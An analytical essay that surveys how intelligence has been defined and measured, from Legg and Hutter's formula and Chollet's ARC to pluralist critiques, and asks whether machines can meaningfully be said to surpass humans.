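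The similarity requirement rules out definitions that would otherwise do well. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. Anyone with a stopwatch could apply this definition, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in the 1960s that explication changes the subject. If an everyday concept puzzles someone, he argued, an exact substitute will not remove the puzzle. He compared offering one to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that a scientist who needs very thin slices of tissue should use a machine built for cutting them.

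Both of them have a point about AI. An engineer comparing two training methods can use any exact measure that predicts what they care about. But someone who asks whether machines will be more intelligent than people is usually worried about something in everyday terms, such as who will make the important decisions. If we answer with a score, we still have to show that it is relevant to that worry.

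### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter made one of the most thorough attempts at an explication. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is also the starting point of MIRI's working definition. They then expressed each part of their definition mathematically.

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that a machine understands instructions, just as a trainer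 uses treats because a dog doesn't. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule for producing the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments where this total can't exceed 1.
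- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated polynomial also fits 2, 4, 6, 8 and gives 58 next, but we would judge someone who chose it less intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this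 appeal to Occam's razor.

To check the formula, Legg and Hutter ranked some simple agents. One that acts at random comes near the bottom. Above it is an agent that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. An agent that remembers two steps does better still, because it can learn a game that rewards it only for switching between "up" and "down". Another looks two steps ahead, so it will climb a slide for the reward of sliding down, even though climbing brings no reward. Deep Blue ranks below the agent with the table, because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter say the ranking of the simple learners is what "we would intuitively expect".

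Legg and Hutter were much less sure where to put a human being. A person should do well in simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, and most of the environments in the sum look nothing like our world. They raised the possibility that people would not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, but said it was hard to know without experiments. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. So even someone who accepts this definition can only estimate how far machines are from surpassing humans, using a practical test based on it.

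The formula itself also has a problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose only two environments mattered, a maze and a card game. In one language, the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, while agent B expects 0.4 and 0.8. A scores about 0.106 and B scores 0.075, so A counts as more intelligent. In another language, the card game takes 3 bits and the maze 5. A then scores 0.05 and B about 0.113, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

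Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change the ranking. They pointed out that switching machines changes the length of any description by no more than a fixed number of bits, since a program can translate from one machine's language to the other's. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so a fixed difference of 20 bits can change that weight by a factor of about a million.

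Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. Hutter had designed a theoretical agent called AIXI, which gets the highest possible score if the same reference machine is used to build it and to test it. Leike and Hutter imagined an environment in which any agent that makes the same first move as AIXI gets no reward forever, and any other agent gets full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, so when tested with that machine, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other agents score close to 1. By a similar method, they found a reference machine on which an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

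Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a good way to say which machines are natural, so we can't yet avoid the problem by using only natural ones. We could require that a short program can translate between a new machine and one we already trust, but then which machines count as natural would depend on which one we trust. We know from the ordinary concept of intelligence, not from the formula, that something is wrong with a measure that gives its highest score for doing nothing.

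### Skill that data can buy

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent performs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that performance at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in the necessary knowledge or giving it a vast number of examples to practise on. Skill gained in either way is little evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

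Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, probably using abilities that would have helped them learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person, but in a machine it may be evidence only of its programmers' intelligence. This also gives Chollet an answer to the complaint that critics change their criteria for intelligence whenever a machine meets them. On his account, people who stopped being impressed by chess programs had learned that a machine can play chess well without having general ability.

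Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Two pupils may speak equally good Spanish, but if one took six months and the other took four years with a private tutor, the first is the better learner. To judge a machine, he considers what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, the range of tasks it can learn, and how much those tasks differ from what it practised. A system that reaches the same skill from less knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. He offers this as a target for research, not as the one true definition. He thought dictionary definitions were no use for that purpose because nobody can measure anything with them.

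He also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require as little knowledge as possible beyond what people are probably born with, so that a machine can't gain an advantage by training on more text.

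This definition differs somewhat from what people mean by "intelligent". In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker likes the definition but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills. A person who can no longer form new memories may still reason well, tell good jokes and win at bridge. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes the same point about machines. Once a trained system stops learning, its efficiency at acquiring anything is zero, but that does not mean it has no intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definition, warns that a test built from one type of puzzle may mainly measure skill at that type of puzzle.

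### Ten abilities and a score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this precise, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of results on many kinds of mental test. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones.

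Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and made each worth 10 percent of a total score, with 100 percent meaning AGI. They divided each ability's share among smaller tasks. The 10 percent for retrieving memories, for instance, consists of 6 percent for producing ideas and words fluently and 4 percent for not making things up. To test whether a system can store new memories, a grader might ask it the next day for the name of someone it met. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. The results for two of OpenAI's models follow.

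| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
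| Total | 27% | 57% |

These scores don't cover models released since, but they show what a definition can add. A reader who thinks GPT-5 deserved more than 57 percent can find the rows that lowered its score and dispute them. The zero for storing memories is especially informative. Users can partly compensate by putting a whole set of documents into a model's working memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues say this hides the weakness and fails on tasks that take weeks.

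The total is less informative because it depends on the weights. If the first four abilities in the table counted for 80 percent and the other six for 20, GPT-5 would score 79 percent. Swapping those shares would lower its score to 46 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 percent and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead.

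Legg and Hutter had already criticised the use of human tests for machines. When a person does well on an IQ test, we can assume that they can do more than answer IQ questions. We can't assume this about a computer, and in 2003 two researchers described a program that could get a respectable IQ score and do very little else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this problem by testing many abilities and by recommending that graders reword questions or use similar new ones. That should catch a system that has memorised the answers, but it doesn't show that the ten abilities matter as much for a machine as they do for a person.

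The scale from Hendrycks and colleagues stops at 100 percent, so it can't show how far a system has surpassed a well-educated adult. They use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but give no score for it.

### Where a definition leads

A definition also affects what people build. The AI researcher Pei Wang argued in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that researchers with different definitions are pursuing different goals, even if they all call their work AI. Some try to copy the structure of the brain, some try to copy human behaviour, and others want machines that solve hard practical problems, whatever the method. Success at one of these goals may contribute little to the others.

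How intelligence is defined affects what programmers try to build, as examples in Legg and Hutter's survey of tests show. If intelligence means passing for human in a typed conversation, as in Alan Turing's test, a programmer has a reason to add fake typing errors and make the machine seem bad at arithmetic. If it means predicting text well, the programmer may work on compressing an encyclopedia, since a program that can predict the next word can also compress the text. There is a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia.

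Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This helps explain his puzzling answer to Kruel that a machine could be "roughly as good as humans" without having the same capabilities. Wang judges a system by how it copes with too little knowledge and time, and two systems that cope in the same way may end up with very different skills.

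Other researchers did not accept Wang's definition. In a 2020 journal commentary on his paper, Richard Sutton defended an older definition by John McCarthy, who gave AI its name: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter had earlier objected to including limited resources in a definition. If every possible system has limited resources, they said, there is no need to mention them, and if some future computer had no such limits, it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Under MIRI's definition, which divides success by the resources used, the rat might count as more intelligent.

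Vastola accepted that people could see aeroplanes improve without defining flight, but in a section of his essay headed "Against non-definition" he argues that trying to define intelligence helps people work out what they are looking for and which questions they can do something about. He says the definition need not be perfectly precise, "just useful". He starts with the physicist Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals and, agreeing with Wang about limits, adds "under constraints". Without that addition, the most intelligent thing imaginable might be a book listing the best response to every possible situation, which would be too big to fit in the universe. Real minds have limited space, energy, time and information, and he thinks this is why they need to learn and reason instead of looking everything up.

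Vastola then applies his definition to the idea, which some people hold, that a sufficiently intelligent machine could work out a theory of quantum gravity almost at once. By his definition, a very intelligent system does as well as anyone could with the information and time it has, but it may still fail. He points out that Copernicus's theory did not at first fit the observations better than the old Earth-centred one, so astronomers who hesitated weren't being stupid. Vastola may be wrong about how hard physics would be for a machine, and he says that smart people probably disagree with him. But his rough definition does separate the question of how intelligent a machine is from the question of how much any intelligence could achieve in its position, which are easy to confuse.

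### Checking definitions against clear cases

Anyone who wants to define intelligence first must choose among many definitions. In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence, and each gave a somewhat different answer. Legg and Hutter later collected about 70 definitions. Chen reviewed six leading candidates, found problems with all of them, and proposed a new definition of intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Nguyen also wants clearer concepts, but doubts that anyone will find a universal definition and offers a list of commonly accepted features instead.

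Precise definitions of intelligence agree no better than loose ones. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept after being given some. If a system studies drawings in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and judges can hardly tell its drawings from the real ones, it is intelligent with respect to that style. Ng's formula defines "hardly" by the largest difference that any of the chosen judges can detect. Suppose developers freeze a language model so that it can't learn anything new, but it continues to answer questions correctly. By Ng's definition, it is still intelligent in the subjects of those questions. On Chollet's measure, it would get no credit for acquiring new skills after that point. On the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues, it could score up to 90 percent.

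When researchers choose between definitions, they go back to cases they already feel sure about. Legg and Hutter, for example, defend their formula by saying that an agent with a table is "surely more intelligent" than one that acts at random. They also reject measuring an animal's intelligence by its number of offspring, since bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on Earth. Ng, by contrast, accepts that a species shows intelligence when it reproduces, because each generation is a new example of the same concept. Most people would take that conclusion as a reason to doubt Ng's definition. Their judgment that rabbits don't show intelligence by breeding can't come from a definition they are still deciding whether to accept.

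So a definition can't come first in every sense. Researchers need clear cases to test it against, as Geach pointed out, and Carnap's requirement of similarity depends on their having some. But agreement on the clear cases doesn't settle the disputed ones. Chollet, Ng, and Legg and Hutter could all agree about Einstein and the toddler and still disagree about a frozen language model. People most want to use a definition in disputed cases like this, where there are the fewest agreed judgments to test it against.

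Legg and Hutter's answer to this is that because they stated their definition in precise mathematical terms, critics have no excuse for not being equally clear and precise. They thought this would improve the debate even if they had made mistakes. Eight years later, Hutter himself helped prove that the score depends on the reference machine. The phrase "a wide range of environments" has the same problem of deciding how much each environment counts, but the problem is harder to see there, and nobody could have proved such a result about so vague a phrase. People who want definitions first can fairly say that a wrong measure is easier to correct than a vague word.

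People can sometimes correct how they use a vague word. They stopped treating skill at chess as a sure sign of general intelligence without having a formula for either. But the change was slow, and people still argue about whether the critics had learned something or were making excuses. If the critics had written down in advance what a chess program would have to do, and what they would conclude if it did, everyone could have checked which it was.

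An exact definition is easier to correct only if people agree on what counts as a mistake. Leike and Hutter's proof was damaging because nobody wanted to defend a measure that gave a nearly perfect score for doing nothing. There is no such agreement about the frozen language model. Chollet could call it a counterexample to Ng's definition because it can't learn, and Ng could call it a counterexample to Chollet's because it still answers correctly. Both definitions are exact enough for us to see where they differ, but neither gives us a basis for deciding which one to correct.

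## The case that there is no single thing to surpass

People who think there is no single thing to surpass would see no point in Chollet and Ng's argument over whether the frozen language model is intelligent. They would say that it can answer questions but can't learn, and that there is no further fact to settle. In their view, the concept of intelligence mistakenly treats many abilities as one quantity, and a more precise definition would repeat that mistake.

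### Realists, pluralists and a desert ant

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard call this view intelligence pluralism and contrast it with intelligence realism in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025). Realists believe that all intelligence comes from one process, that scientists can discover what it is, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Legg and Hutter's formula fits this description because it scores a person, a rat and a chess program on the same scale. Pluralists think that minds work by many different processes, that we can understand each process only in the surroundings where it developed, and that there is no common standard for ranking them.

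Pluralists give the example of the desert ant. When it looks for food, it keeps track of how far it has gone and in which direction, and uses this to find its way back to the nest. Biologists call this method path integration. It works well in a desert with no landmarks but would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and an animal does better by remembering landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no single method of navigation is best for every animal.

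A realist can reply that an ant and a hiker solve the same problem, getting home without complete information, by different means. Pluralists answer that only an outside observer sees one problem here, because the ant and the hiker have different bodies and surroundings and so face different problems. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison would have to judge each creature in its own environment, so we could compare it only with itself.

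The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. We could lead an ant and a hiker away from the same spot in the desert, measure how close each comes to finding it again, and then repeat the test in a forest. The ant might win in the desert and the hiker in the forest. Those results would hold whether or not we decided that the two had faced the same problem. We can therefore say which is the better navigator, as long as we specify the terrain.

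Pluralism also has a problem that Oldenburg and colleagues raise themselves. If a creature is intelligent whenever it copes well in its own surroundings, every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to others, or how innovative it is compared with them. But danger has several dimensions too. A tiger and a virus are dangerous in such different ways that we might refuse to rank them, though everyone would agree that a tiger is more dangerous than a hamster. If pluralists allow that comparison, they need to explain why "more intelligent" can't work in the same way.

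Few researchers hold either view in full. Someone may believe that a single process underlies all intelligence and still test machines one ability at a time, because nobody has a universal test. Others say only that one system is more intelligent than another at a particular task.

The two views still lead people to interpret the same results differently. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* called GPT-4 an early version of AGI and treated its success in many subjects as progress along a single line. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that such a line exists. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of this kind to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Sohl-Dickstein's gliders, by contrast, were a step towards powered flight. Rising scores are consistent with either comparison, so more scores of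 the same kind won't tell us which one fits.

### Minds on a line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more moderate than the pluralists who reject all comparison. They describe intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting point. But they object to then converting success at many goals in many environments into a position on a single scale.

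The linear model they attack puts minds in order but doesn't assume any particular speed of progress. It can be hard to notice. A graph of an intelligence explosion, for example, usually has time on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis, which only makes sense if minds can be put in order. The model also ranks a chess program below the people it beats at chess because people can do so many other things. That ranking assumes that breadth counts for more than skill at a single task.

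Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that an intelligence explosion could happen even if minds can't be ranked on a single scale. He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger still, even if nobody can say whether Tyson or Schwarzenegger is the stronger man. In the same way, a machine that designs better chips than people do could help to build a better chip designer. This loop needs only one ability that feeds back on itself, and we can measure that ability without ranking whole minds. But anyone who claims that intelligence in general will double every year does need the scale that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say is missing.

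Human-level intelligence is the usual reference point on a single scale of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this standard is shifting, vague and "arguably unprincipled". Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling, so it isn't clear why humans should be the standard instead. People learn to talk easily but find abstract logic difficult, and they can keep only a few things in mind at once. Using ourselves as the standard gives a lot of weight to what we happen to be good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think judging a machine this way can be as unfair as a dolphin faulting us for our poor skills in the sea.

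It is also unclear which humans set the level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition. An accountant with a spreadsheet and a shepherd without one would set very different levels for arithmetic.

These are good objections to using human level as a landmark for all minds, but they are weaker against the claim that machines will surpass people. Someone who asks whether a girl will outgrow her mother is comparing two particular people, without treating the mother as the standard of height. Good also didn't have to choose a typical human, because his machine had to surpass "any man however clever".

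For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the more serious problem is that there may be no general capacity for the line to measure. Human vision is their example. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as AI researchers learned when they tried to make computers do it. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude much of what human brains do, but including it means deciding how much weight to give it relative to abilities like solving word puzzles. The same problem arises for grasping objects, following speech and responding to other people's emotions.

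This is why they expect every scoring system to have a plausible rival, just as Model Y rivals Model X. They consider a formula in which serious incompetence at something important lowers the whole score, however well the machine does elsewhere. A chess program could then not earn a high score by chess alone. But somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important and how poor a performance counts as serious incompetence.

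Rival models can still rank some pairs of minds the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That comparison is sound even without an agreed way to measure narrowness.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose replacing the line with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours. It can resemble ours outwardly, by behaving as we do, or inwardly, by getting its results through the same processes. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is the strangest intelligence we have met. A strange intelligence may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and it may make mistakes that hardly any person would.

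Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which exceed human ability in at least one respect and fall below it in others. Schneider warns that people who wait for a machine that behaves just like a human before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard, because machines may never go through a humanlike stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where everyone who reaches the top must pass the three-quarter mark but can take a different path. They add that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

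The distinction affects what we can infer from a mistake. Suppose an image-recognition program takes a strawberry for a toy poodle. If all minds could be ranked on one scale, a mistake that no human would make might show that the program was far below us. But if abilities vary separately, it shows that the program has a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that we lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one high score doesn't show that a machine is good at anything else, as Legg and Hutter had already said of IQ tests. The point applies both to critics who cite absurd errors and to enthusiasts who cite test scores.

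Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that the mixture will last, because people will probably continue to outperform AI at some things as long as its architecture differs from ours. They therefore think a general superintelligence is much less likely than a system with mixed abilities. This doesn't follow from the rest of their argument, because a machine could be ahead on every dimension of intelligence, however many there are. A different design doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead at something, either. A pocket calculator works nothing like a clerk with a pencil, but the clerk isn't faster at any kind of long division.

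### Are people general?

Critics of the single scale often say that human intelligence is itself specialised. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, give the fullest recent version of this argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history. He is superb compared with other people, but an ordinary computer can run a program that plays much better. They conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest of us. They argue that people think they are general because they don't notice the enormous number of things they can't do.

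Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every problem. A method that expects patterns to continue, for instance, will do well on problems where they continue and badly on problems where they suddenly reverse. They add that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each approaches zero.

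LeCun had said much the same on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed than LeCun by chess, because people invented both chess and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

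Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory. The two sides use "general" in different senses. Hassabis has in mind the sort of thing a person could do in principle, such as matching a chess program by working through its every step by hand, given enough paper and patience. Goldfeder and colleagues care about what people can do within practical limits, and a person using this method would run out of time in every tournament.

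Their replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns something new. They prefer this to a list of skills because such a list would have no end.

The definition is surprising for an argument that starts by rejecting general intelligence. It requires a machine to be able to exceed us at "any" task, though the machine may learn each task first, whereas Bostrom asked only for "virtually all domains of interest". If such a system is possible, machines can surpass people in a very strong sense. Human specialisation doesn't prevent this, and if Carlsen is bad at chess, a machine can beat him more easily.

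Comparing machines by how fast they learn also requires weighting tasks. If one machine learns languages quickly and surgery slowly, and another does the opposite, we can't say which adapts faster until we decide how much each task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

They expect the best AI to consist of specialists, and they doubt that one system will be the best at both folding proteins and folding laundry. But they accept that one system might be the best at both if it contained separate specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. A laundry worker who loses a job to such a machine is no better off because a different part of it folds proteins.

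### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers evaluate how generally a model performs rather than how intelligent it is. They found that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's puzzle test, did not always do better on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. So a test that supposedly measures intelligence may be a poor guide to which model people will find useful.

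People tend to make three assumptions about intelligence together. Generality is the aim of doing well at many tasks, stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent them all, and realism is the belief that a hidden capacity called intelligence produces the results. A thought experiment is meant to show that generality doesn't require the other two. Three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports. The second treats only handball and badminton as important and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third searches for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and doesn't find a satisfactory one. The first engineer builds the best robot without asking whether athletic intelligence exists.

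Their basic definition of generality is an average:

generality of model M = the sum, over all tasks t, of Q(t) × f(t)

Here f(t) is how well the model does at task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is that task's share of the environment. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.6 at badminton and 0.3 at polo. If the three sports are equally common, its generality is 0.6. If polo makes up half of the matches and the others a quarter each, it falls to 0.525. Dhar and colleagues no longer need a hidden capacity, but they have to choose how to weight the tasks, so two people who disagreed about what intelligence consists of can now disagree about which tasks make up the environment.

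Dhar and colleagues recognise that two models might have the same average although one fails at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. So they add a measure of generality based on a graph of success against difficulty. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along the scale of difficulty, so a smaller spread means a more general model.

This formula can give a better model a lower generality score. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and fails at everything harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 2. The second can do everything the first can and more, but it scores about 1.2 for generality and the first scores about 3.5, because the second model's successes cover a wider range of difficulty. Most people would say the second model had surpassed the first, and they would be right to trust that judgement over the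 formula.

Dhar and colleagues say that intelligence may exist, but that evaluators gain nothing by mentioning it if they can explain in some other way why abilities go together. That is a reason to describe machines in different words, but the change in wording wouldn't affect a forecast that machines will outperform people at a very wide range of tasks.

### False, meaningless or incomplete

The technology writer Kevin Kelly popularised many of these ideas in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. He complained that people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the low end, a genius at the high end and a superintelligence beyond that. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and said science has no evidence for any such order. According to Kelly,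 a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which hardly any human could do. He preferred to think of AI as an alien intelligence, valuable because it thinks differently from us.

Kelly drew several conclusions from this without separating them. He called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He also predicted that no single AI will do everything we do better, just as two hundred years of industry have not produced a single machine that can beat an average person at every physical task. He said AIs already exceed us in some respects, such as arithmetic, and will exceed us in many more.

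The first two conclusions don't fit together easily. If nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to be smarter than people, nobody can predict that it won't happen. Kelly could make his prediction because he took the claim to mean that a machine would be better than us at everything we do.

The claim that machines will surpass humans can be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the reply's writer at all of these, and is therefore a better centre fielder, though nobody has combined the skills into one score. One commenter objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but understand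 the components of intelligence less well. That makes it harder to establish that a machine is ahead in all of them, but we can still understand what being ahead would mean.

The same inference is one of the targets of *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day parody that "proves" machines can never be larger than people. The paper argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it might refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and that any machine will surely be larger than humans on some of these measures and smaller on others. An ocean liner refutes this because it is larger than any human on all of them.

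The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) enjoyed the jokes but thought they relied on a false comparison, because mass has a simple quantitative definition and people have tried and failed to find one for intelligence. His objection doesn't save the argument that the parody mocks, since size in the everyday sense also has several measures. But he is right that size is a much easier case. A shipbuilder who doubles a ship's length, width and height makes it larger on every measure, whereas only evidence can show whether abilities grow together in machines.

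A pluralist who still wants to call the claim that machines will surpass humans "meaningless" needs a stronger premise, that the abilities of different kinds of minds can't be compared even one at a time. Some pluralists accept this. Under the most pluralist position in the scheme that Oldenburg and colleagues use to classify researchers, any comparison between systems is a "category error". Anyone who holds this position must also give up the claim that a dog is more intelligent than a worm. LeCun can't consistently hold it, because he says that AI systems are not as smart as a house cat.

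People who think the claim is false need a premise about what engineers can build. Kelly argued that no designer can optimise everything, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs and none of them very well. But such trade-offs apply between designs with similar resources. A small shop has to choose between stocking more bread and more fish, while a supermarket can stock more of both than the local baker and fishmonger. Kelly may be right about machines, but that is a factual question, and new machines could prove him wrong.

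The most modest conclusion is that people should restate the claim one ability at a time. This assumes only that abilities vary separately enough for a single verdict to leave out something important. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recommends treating a claim that AI has matched people at translation or coding as evidence of a specialised competence under particular conditions, and then asking which parts of human competence machines are copying or bypassing. Kelly's later Technium essay, *Three Modes of Cognition*, starts such a list by dividing humanlike intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning.

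Defenders of the ordinary concept can accept all this. Alexander never assumed a single scale, and he declined to rank Einstein against Beethoven. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already applies to separate abilities, because a machine meets it by exceeding people in nearly every domain, however little the domains have in common. Both can also agree with CITP that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, in one respect after another, rather than on a single date.

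In *Complementary Intelligence*, Togelius (2026) calls it harmful to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent, because the question distracts people from differences in kind. It may, but someone who wants to know whether a machine will be better than any general at planning a war is asking about one ability, and Togelius's objection gives them no reason to stop asking about it.

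## What a comparison without a definition can establish

To decide whether a machine is better than a general at planning a war, we need to compare them on only one ability. "More intelligent" usually covers several abilities, and nobody has settled how much each one counts. Linguists and philosophers have studied such comparisons for decades, and their work helps show which ones are true however we weigh the abilities.

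Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, used "clever" as an example. Suppose cleverness consists of just two skills, one with numbers and one with people. Sue is better with numbers, and Dick is better with people. If their employer needs an accountant, only skill with numbers may matter, and then "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is true. If the employer needs someone to calm angry customers, the same sentence may be false. But if both skills matter and there is no accepted way of weighing them, Klein thinks the sentence is neither true nor false.

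The linguist Frank Heny objected that nobody can apply a word by two different criteria within one sentence. If so, "Sue is clever, and so is Dick" would be false when each has only one of the skills. Klein replied that a listener who knew both would take the speaker to mean that they are clever in different ways. If the speaker then asked which was cleverer, the listener wouldn't know how to answer.

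The only doubt about "tall" is where tallness begins. Van Rooij (2011) points out in *Vagueness and linguistics* that "clever" is open to a further doubt, because someone may do well in some respects and badly in others.

Two people need not be equally clever just because neither is cleverer than the other. Klein imagines that Jude is better at mental arithmetic and Mona at proof theory. If they were equally clever, in the way that two people can be equally tall, the slightest improvement in Jude's arithmetic would make Jude cleverer than Mona, but hardly anyone would say that it did. The example also shows that a comparison may remain unsettled even when "mathematics" is the only criterion.

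### When every definition would agree

In 1975 the philosopher Hans Kamp explained how a comparison can be true when the adjective in it has no exact meaning. As D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, present his rule, x is at least as F as y when no acceptable way of making F precise counts y as F and x as not F. In symbols:

x ≥ y if and only if there is no p in P such that F(y, p) and not F(x, p)

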